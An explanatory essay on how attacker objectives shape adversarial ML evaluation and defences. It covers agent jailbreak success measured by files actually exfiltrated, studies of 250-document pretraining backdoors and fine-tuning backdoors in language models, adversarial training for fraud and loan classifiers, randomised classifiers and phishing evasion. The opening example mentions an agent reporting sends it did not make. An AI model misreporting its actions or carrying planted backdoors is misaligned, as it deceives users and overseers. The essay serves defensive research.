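Suppose an attacker wants an office assistant to send a confidential contract to an outside address. In 70 of 100 attempts, the agent writes that it has sent the contract. The mail server logged 40 emails to that address, 25 of them with the right file attached. A judge that reads only the agent's messages would report a 70% success rate, but the attacker received the contract only 25 times.

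The server's records show whether the contract arrived, so there is no need to judge whether an agent that failed to send it refused, misunderstood or made a mistake. They don't show what the contract is worth to the attacker. If the attacker already had a copy, all 25 successes are worthless, and even if the contract is valuable, only the first copy is useful. An attacker who needs a single copy should therefore maximise the chance of at least one success.

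The penalty for collateral damage also has a clear meaning here. If the agent stops working on the user's task during the attack, the user may notice and intervene. Researchers can check for this damage too, by recording whether the agent completed the task.

Some harmful agent tasks still need a judge. AgentHarm, a benchmark of such tasks, checks some results by program but, as Nikolić and colleagues note, uses a language model to judge questions like whether a phishing email is convincing. AgentHarm found that the one jailbreak it tested caused little loss of ability. In a preliminary test by Zhu and colleagues, however, several jailbreaks reduced performance on an agent task by 40% on average, even though the model was a version of Opus 4.6 trained to be helpful without the usual refusals.

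Small losses in accuracy could add up in long tasks. If an agent has to complete ten steps and gets each one right 95% of the time, it finishes 60% of its tasks. If a jailbreak lowers this to 90% per step, it finishes only 35%. A test of single questions would show a loss of about 5%, but the attacker would complete 42% fewer tasks.

### 250 poisoned documents and a goal that is easy to measure

Language models first learn from a huge collection of text, mostly from the public web, in a stage called *pretraining*. An attacker may be able to add poisoned documents to that collection by publishing web pages. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controls a fixed share of the text, such as 0.1%, but controlling a fixed share becomes harder as the collection grows.

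Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether an attack's success depends on the share of poisoned documents in the training data or on their number. They pretrained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving most of the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a trigger phrase preceded random text. These documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make the model produce gibberish after the trigger and behave normally without it.

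The measure of success was *perplexity*, which is high when text is hard to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant noticeable degradation. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but 100 were not enough. For the largest model, 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text. Controlling 0.1% of the same text would have taken about 155,000 documents of that length.

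Souly and colleagues chose gibberish because they could measure it during pretraining, whereas most other backdoors show up only after further training teaches the model to follow instructions. In classifier terms, gibberish is close to a class-untargeted goal, because almost any nonsense counts. An attacker who wants a model to recommend a particular product or leak a file, by contrast, needs a specific output at the right moment.

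Gibberish is also of limited use to an attacker. It could make a product useless whenever the trigger phrase appears, which might suit a saboteur who can insert the phrase into documents the product processes. But users would see the failure immediately, and someone who wants to steal data would need the model to keep behaving plausibly during the theft.

The experiments still show that a larger training set does not necessarily dilute an attack, and this finding does not depend on the figure of 250. Suppose a more profitable behaviour took 100 times as many documents, or 25,000, and this number also stayed the same as models grew. The attacker would still need only about a sixth of the documents required to control 0.1% of the largest training set. If the number instead grew with both the complexity of the behaviour and the size of the model, the gibberish result would be a poor guide to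 how many documents that attack needs. Souly and colleagues leave open whether more complex behaviours need more data.

They also tested two other goals on a smaller scale. In one, a trigger made a partly trained model with 6.9 billion parameters switch from English to German. This goal is more specific than producing gibberish because the output must be coherent German. The number of poisoned examples again mattered more than their share of the training data. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened the backdoor.

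The other goal was closer to what an attacker might want. During *fine-tuning*, a later and much smaller stage of training, two chat models learned from poisoned examples to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For Llama 3.1 8B, increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples made little difference to the number of poisoned examples needed. The judge only separated compliance from refusal, so the success rate covers only the first of the four links and doesn't show whether the answers were correct. The attacker also needs access to the fine-tuning data, which is harder to get than posting text on the public web.

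A backdoor planted during pretraining must also survive the later stages of training to affect a finished product. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) credits Souly and colleagues with showing that such backdoors survive, but Souly and colleagues explicitly state that they did not test this. The 2026 paper examines whether poisoned web text can make a finished agent carry out a chosen action, which is closer to a real attacker's goal.

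*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) makes a similar distinction about data theft. According to the paper, the 250-document result makes attacks on training data more plausible but does not prove that the same number of documents could teach a much larger model to steal data. A direct test would require planting that behaviour during pretraining, putting the model through its usual later training, and then checking whether the data reached the attacker.

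## What a wrong guess about the attacker costs the defender

Anyone who trains or tests a model against simulated attacks has to assume an objective for the attacker, usually without knowing what real attackers want. If the assumption is wrong, the defender may give up accuracy to protect against attacks nobody would make, or leave the model open to profitable ones.

### Training against one attacker and facing another

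Kireev and colleagues tested this on card payments and home loans. They trained some networks against a cost-bounded adversary, who spends up to a fixed budget on any input, and others against a utility-bounded adversary, who attacks only when the gain minus the cost reaches a margin. They then tested each network with both kinds of attack.

Both defences use *adversarial training*, in which an attack alters the training examples before the network learns from them. They differ in how much that attack may spend on an example $x$:

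$$B(x) = B \qquad \text{or} \qquad B(x) = \max\{0,\; g(x) - \tau\}$$

The second budget is the profit-seeker's budget, gain $g(x)$ minus margin $\tau$, with negative values set to zero. With a margin of \$200, the budget for a \$150 payment is zero, so training leaves the payment unaltered.

The greedy attack from the previous experiments needs thousands of model queries per example, which is too slow for training. Kireev and colleagues replaced it with projected gradient descent on a simplified problem, where a categorical feature such as device type can change by a fraction. A change never costs more in the simplified problem than in the real one, so training searches a space that contains every attack the adversary can afford, along with many inputs that could not exist.

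| Defence trained against | Fixed-budget attacker | Profit-seeking attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed budget | Works on both datasets, up to the budget used in training | Helps on card payments; helps little on home loans, and one model made the attacker's average profit higher |
| Profit margin | Helps on both datasets, more so with a lower margin | Helps on both datasets |

Even a defence matched to the attacker's objective fails if it was trained against far too low a budget. An attacker with \$1,000 to spend still made a high profit against a network trained against a \$10 budget.

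Kireev and colleagues compare these defences with an undefended network and with a masked model, which sets every feature that the attacker can change to zero in both training and use. The masked model is immune to all the attacks in the study, so a less accurate defence has no advantage over it.

| Model | Accuracy, card payments | Accuracy, home loans |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 77% | 68% |
| Smallest training budget | 73% (\$1) | 68% (\$10) |
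| Largest training budget | 66% (\$30) | 63% (\$4,000) |
| Highest training margin | 75% (\$500) | 68% (\$1 million) |
| Lowest training margin | 68% (\$0) | 57% (\$300,000) |
| Changeable features masked | 68.5% | 55.6% |

Random guessing gets about 50% on both datasets. (The paper also gives 75.5% for the undefended payment model in a separate table, so small differences between rows mean little.) On the third dataset, of Twitter bots, masking reduced accuracy only from 77.5% to 77.3%. That left almost no lost accuracy for a more sophisticated defence to recover, and Kireev and colleagues did not test one.

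### Why the fixed budget failed on loans

On card payments, a \$30 budget pays for every change the attacker can make, so training against an attacker with that budget covers every attack, whatever the attacker's objective. The resulting defence also works well against a profit-seeking attacker because the two attackers have nearly the same options.

A fraudster who applies for a \$600,000 home loan and wants a profit of at least \$400,000 can spend up to \$200,000 disguising the application, which is 50 times the largest budget used in training (\$4,000). The main expensive disguise is sharing a stranger's good credit, which costs \$10,000 a round. The formula used in training allows part of a round, so \$4,000 raises a credit score from 0.5 to about 0.62. The fraudster can pay \$30,000 for three rounds, which raises the score to 0.94, and still keep almost the whole loan.

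Kireev and colleagues do not explain why training against the \$4,000 budget increased the attacker's average profit. Training may have made the network rely less on features that are cheap to fake, such as the applicant's email or diploma, and more on credit scores, which are expensive to change on a \$4,000 budget but cheap to change compared with the loan. The defence may also have stopped mainly the attacks on small loans, which would raise the average profit per successful attack even if the total fell.

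The utility-bounded defence gives each loan a budget in proportion to what an attacker would be willing to spend. For a loan of \$1.2 million and a margin of \$1 million, that is \$200,000. Training with this margin cut the attack's success rate by 40% without measurably reducing accuracy. Since this training alters only applications for more than \$1 million, some of the protection must have spread to smaller loans, presumably because the network learned to rely less on the changeable features.

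It also has an advantage on card payments. Because the amount is one of the inputs, the network can ignore the device and card type on large payments and still use them on small ones. Accuracy falls to 73% with a \$200 margin and to 66% with a \$30 budget for every payment.

That 66% is lower than the accuracy of the masked model, which is odd because this network has more features. The simplified attack may be the reason. At \$0.10 for a change of device, a \$30 budget permits a shift in the device feature up to 300 times as large as a real change, and the network has to classify these unrealistic inputs correctly. The networks trained with margins of \$10 and \$0 were also less accurate than the masked model, so a defender who wants protection that strong would do better to delete the three features.

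At the same accuracy, utility-bounded training always left the profit-seeker with less than cost-bounded training did. Against attackers with fixed budgets, cost-bounded training worked better when the budgets were small, and utility-bounded training worked better when they were largest. Kireev and colleagues conclude that a defender who does not know the attacker's objective should assume the attacker seeks profit. The comparison supports this for payments and loans, where gains vary widely and the defender can get them from the data. However, it used only two datasets and one type of neural network, and its prices were hypothetical.

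Utility-bounded training also assumes that the attacker's gain is fixed, which attackers may violate. When Kireev and colleagues let the fraudster change the payment amount, the defended networks remained more robust than the undefended one, but the link between margin and protection disappeared. Some networks trained with a high margin resisted better than networks trained with a low one. The researchers suspect that the fixed-gain assumption was the cause.

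### Choosing between two classifiers at random

A defender with two spam filters could pick one at random for each message, so a spammer never knows which one to fool. In *Optimal Randomized Classification in Adversarial Settings*, Vorobeychik and Li (2014) worked out how often to use each filter. The answer depends almost entirely on whether the attacker carefully picks one input or tampers with many.

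In the model, classifier 1 has error rate $\varepsilon_1$ and classifier 2 has error rate $\varepsilon_2 \le \varepsilon_1$. The two classifiers disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. The defender uses classifier 1 with probability $p$ and classifier 2 otherwise.

The attacker first learns how the system behaves by watching its past decisions. Vorobeychik and Li prove that an attacker can efficiently copy any single classifier that the defender could efficiently learn, because the defender's decisions are labelled training data. Suppose the defender instead chooses at random between two classifiers, using one with probability $p$ and the other with probability $1-p$, and the two disagree on a share $\Delta$ of inputs. The best copy then mispredicts the system on a share $\Delta \min\{p, 1-p\}$ of inputs, which is largest at $p = 1/2$.

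In what they call a *targeted* attack, the attacker chooses an input that is certain to fool one of the classifiers. If the defender happens to use the other, the attack works only when the two agree, with probability $1 - \Delta$. The chances of success are

$$\text{fooling classifier 1:}\;\; 1 - (1-p)\Delta \qquad\quad \text{fooling classifier 2:}\;\; 1 - p\Delta$$

The attacker chooses the more effective of the two attacks. Raising $p$ makes the first attack more effective and the second less so, so the defender does best when the two are equally effective, at $p = 1/2$. The classifiers' ordinary error rates do not matter, because the attacker always finds an input that the classifier gets wrong.

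An *indiscriminate* attack in their paper affects a share $f$ of all inputs and makes the system wrong on all of them. (Unlike the poisoning attacks described earlier, it can also work by changing the inputs.) The total error rate is then

$$f + (1-f)\big(p\,\varepsilon_1 + (1-p)\,\varepsilon_2\big)$$

The defender can influence only the inputs that the attack missed, and on those the more accurate classifier is better. The best choice is therefore $p = 0$, with no randomisation.

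For example, suppose the error rates are 10% and 5%, the classifiers disagree on 12% of inputs, and an indiscriminate attack affects 30%.

| Defender's policy | Errors without an attack | Success of a targeted attack | Errors under an indiscriminate attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always use the better classifier | 5% | 100% | 33.5% |
| Use each half the time | 7.5% | 94% | 35.25% |

If a defender prepares for indiscriminate attacks but faces a targeted one, the attacker's success rate rises by 6 percentage points. The opposite mistake raises the error rate by 1.75 points, and preparing for targeted attacks also adds 2.5 points of error when there is no attack.

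The 6 points may be worth less than they look. Two good classifiers cannot disagree often, since $\Delta$ is at most $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$. If both have 5% error, randomising cannot lower the success rate of a targeted attack below 95%. A spammer who can resend the same message will soon have it checked by the filter that lets it through. If the attacker knows enough to find an input that fools both classifiers, randomising does not help.

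The formula for targeted attacks even rewards the defender for using bad classifiers, because they disagree with each other more. Vorobeychik and Li call that strategy clearly unreasonable in practice and take it as a sign that a model with only targeted attacks is too narrow. Similarly, in their experiments on Enron emails, randomising between two filters with different features made the system harder to copy, but the advantage faded as the filters had more training data and became more alike.

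The attacker's objective also matters within indiscriminate attacks. Suppose an attack on classifier 1 affects 10% of inputs, while an attack on classifier 2 affects 30%. If the attacker targets whichever classifier the system uses more often, the defender can draw the attack to classifier 1 by using it just over half the time, which reduces the total error from 33.5% to about 17%. But an attacker who wants to maximise the defender's errors will still attack classifier 2, and the same defence then raises the total error from 33.5% to about 35%.

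### Which rules the attacker follows

Gilmer, Adams and colleagues argued in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) that most papers on defences studied an abstract game with no connection to a specific security problem. In that game, the attacker is given an input and may change it only slightly. They sorted attackers by which inputs each can submit, from those who must make an imperceptible change to a given input to those who can submit anything. Few of the security problems they considered required the attacker to make imperceptible changes; someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign, for example, can knock the sign over.

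An attacker who can choose any input may not need to alter one. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of ordinary inputs, an attacker who tries them at random will find an error after 20 attempts on average. A defence that makes the model resist small changes but raises its error on ordinary inputs to 10% reduces that average to 10 attempts.

*Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) describes the usual standard of robustness as correctly classifying a certain percentage of attacked test inputs. It similarly says it is unclear how this standard applies to deployed systems.

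### What real attackers have done

The best-known attempt to find out is *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2023). The paper grew out of a 2022 seminar that opened with a survey of people who work with machine learning, most of whom did not seem to regard the attacks in the research literature as a problem. Seminar participants from industry repeatedly said that real attackers guess.

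Apruzzese and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident caused by an adversarial example or by an attacker who had used a model's gradients. They then obtained data from a security company whose deep-learning system detects phishing websites, which imitate real ones to steal passwords or money. In July 2022 the system could not confidently classify roughly 9,000 pages, which went to human experts. Most of these pages were unlike anything in its training data. In a small subset of the rest, the researchers found evasion techniques known for decades.

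In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues collected messages that employees of five companies reported over ten months. Every message had passed all the security layers in place. The researchers had to build their own tool to get past *cloaking*, in which a site hides its harmful content from automated scanners. A phisher who uses cloaking can evade a classifier without changing the page the victim sees.

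Each sample leaves out some attackers:

| Evidence | Who is in the sample | Who is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Attacks that somebody noticed and reported | Attacks that nobody noticed |
| 9,000 phishing pages | Pages that left the detector unsure | Pages that it confidently judged harmless |
| Reported phishing emails | Messages that fooled the filters but not the recipient | Messages that fooled both |

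The gap in the second row matters because an attacker with good access to the model would aim for a confident error, as Biggio and Roli argue, and a page that caused one would never reach the human experts. The study shows that simple tricks are common and can work, but it is weak evidence that sophisticated attacks are rare. Apruzzese and colleagues end their presentation by asking whether real attackers compute gradients, and answer that they cannot prove it yet.

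Later papers sometimes cite the finding as if it were conclusive. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats that there is no concrete evidence of anyone using gradients to evade an intrusion detector, and argues that resource-intensive defences are therefore not worthwhile. It plausibly explains this lack of evidence by noting that outsiders cannot see a deployed detector's gradients and that operators do not build these systems for outsiders to query. But its evidence about real attacks comes from the earlier study.

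Each of the three samples either predates or doesn't cover the newest AI tools, which may have made sophisticated attacks easier to prepare. The samples also provide little evidence about saboteurs, competitors or people with a grudge, because two consist entirely of phishing.

A financially motivated phisher has to get past the detector and then deceive the victim. A page that fools the detector earns the attacker nothing if the victim recognises the fraud. In a dissertation on phishing detectors, Yuan treats these as separate questions and tests whether pages altered to fool the detector also deceive people. An attack objective that counts only the detector's errors leaves out whether the victim is deceived.

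Deployed systems add more steps. Apruzzese and colleagues describe Facebook's spam defence as a series of layers that combine machine learning with other methods. The first layers block large-scale attacks, including those that send many test queries, and deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The attacker has to get past every layer and does not see the result immediately. If three layers each stopped half of the remaining spam, a perfect attack on the last one alone would raise the share that gets through from 12.5% to 25%. Testing that layer by itself would show a rise from 50% to 100%.

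Attackers also spend money and effort, which researchers rarely measure. Apruzzese and colleagues found 88 papers on adversarial machine learning among 1,549 published at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021. Only three gave a cost in dollars, and none measured human effort. The usual measure was the number of queries.

Judging an attack by its number of queries can mislead, as a 2021 contest to evade phishing detectors shows. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. Both relied on their knowledge of phishing instead of an optimiser. If a query costs a cent, the winners saved \$2.88 compared with the third-place team, but a criminal would probably have preferred to finish earlier.

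### The case for assuming the worst

A defender may still want to ignore this evidence about motives, because motives are hard to observe and can change after training. Preparing for any error avoids the need to guess. If no permitted change to an input can alter its label, no attacker gains anything by changing that input, whichever error they want and however much they value it.

The masked models of Kireev and colleagues have this guarantee for every input and at any budget. Masking lowers accuracy by only 0.2 points on the Twitter data, and a defender who accepts that loss doesn't need to know what bot owners want. Accuracy falls by about 7 to 8 points on card payments. On home loans it falls by 12 points, because masking removes the 28 of 33 features that the attacker can change, and the remaining model is only 5.5 points better than guessing.

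The guarantee holds only within the limits the defender sets. Cost-bounded training also treats every error as equally bad, but it failed on home loans because the attacker could spend far more than \$4,000. Assuming the worst about the attacker's goal did not protect against underestimating the attacker's budget. On loans, the goal and the budget are hard to separate, since what an attacker stands to gain determines how much they will spend.

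Adversarial training provides no guarantee. It makes the attacks the researchers tried less successful, but a better attack may do more damage.

Robust accuracy, the usual worst-case measure, takes the worst change to each input but then averages over inputs. A model with 98% robust accuracy resists every permitted change to 98% of the test inputs, but an attacker who can choose which inputs to use will choose from the other 2%. Protection against any error therefore fully covers every narrower goal only if it extends to every input the attacker might choose.

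### The case for a payoff

Defending a model against all errors lowers its accuracy for users who never meet an attacker. *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation* (2025), from the fraud-detection company Feedzai, reports a 4% to 7% loss of performance on data without attacks. The defense prevents larger losses under attack, which range from 30% to a drop to the level of random guessing.

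Whether a worst-case defence is worthwhile depends on how often attacks happen. Suppose a defended model always performs 5% worse, whether or not it is under attack, and an undefended model performs 30% worse during an attack. If the business loses money in proportion, the defence saves money when attacks are under way more than one sixth of the time. If the attack reduces performance by 50%, the threshold falls to one tenth. Defenders therefore need an estimate of the attacker's behaviour even to decide whether to use a worst-case defence. Apruzzese and colleagues similarly argue that developers will not build a defence against an unlikely attack, and that defences which stop only attackers with limited knowledge still have value.

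The strongest evidence for payoff-based training is the loan experiment, where it protected the valuable inputs that a fixed budget left exposed. But a defender who correctly assumes the attacker wants a payoff can still choose the wrong margin. A bank that trains with a \$500 margin does not directly protect payments below \$500. If a fraudster can automate the disguise and send 5,000 payments of \$100 each, the unprotected payments total \$500,000.

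Kireev and colleagues point out that a defender needs only a lower bound on the attacker's costs, because a system that resists an attack when it is cheap also resists it when it costs more. By the same reasoning, a defender who trains against profit-seekers should overestimate their gain and underestimate the profit margin they require. Each adjustment makes training cover more attacks and probably lowers accuracy. If every estimate is as cautious as possible, the payoff-based defence becomes the worst-case one. Kireev and colleagues say the main limitation of their work is how much a defender has to estimate.

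In Vorobeychik and Li's model, a defender who fears targeted attacks most will randomise, and one who expects spam will not. Neither policy is a safe default, although in the example above a wrong guess in either direction did little harm compared with the attack itself.

### A low average and a large loss

An average over inputs can hide who bears the errors, whichever objective the defender trains against. Suppose a bank faces 10,000 fraudulent payments, of which 9,900 are worth \$50 each and 100 are worth \$10,000 each. The bank tests two defences against the strongest attack it has.

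| | Defence A | Defence B |
|---|---|---|
| \$50 payments missed | 99 (1%) | 495 (5%) |
| \$10,000 payments missed | 80 (80%) | 5 (5%) |
| Overall share missed | 1.79% | 5% |
| Money lost | \$804,950 | \$74,750 |

Defence A misses about a third as many payments but loses almost eleven times as much money. Kireev and colleagues warn of this case, where a defence suits most examples but a few high-impact ones cause serious losses.

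The harm need not be financial. If the overall error rate is $e$ and a group makes up a share $s$ of the inputs, the error rate within the group can be as high as

$$\min\{1,\; e/s\}$$

A model with 2% error overall could be wrong about every member of a group that makes up 2% of applicants. The subpopulation attacks described earlier are designed to produce this pattern.

Defenders who know what each input is worth can report the money lost next to the error rate, as in the table. Otherwise, they can still report the error rate for each group large enough to measure, and use the formula to find the highest possible error rate for smaller groups. For example, if a test set of 10,000 includes a group of 20 people, an overall error rate of 0.2% could mean the model gets all 20 wrong.
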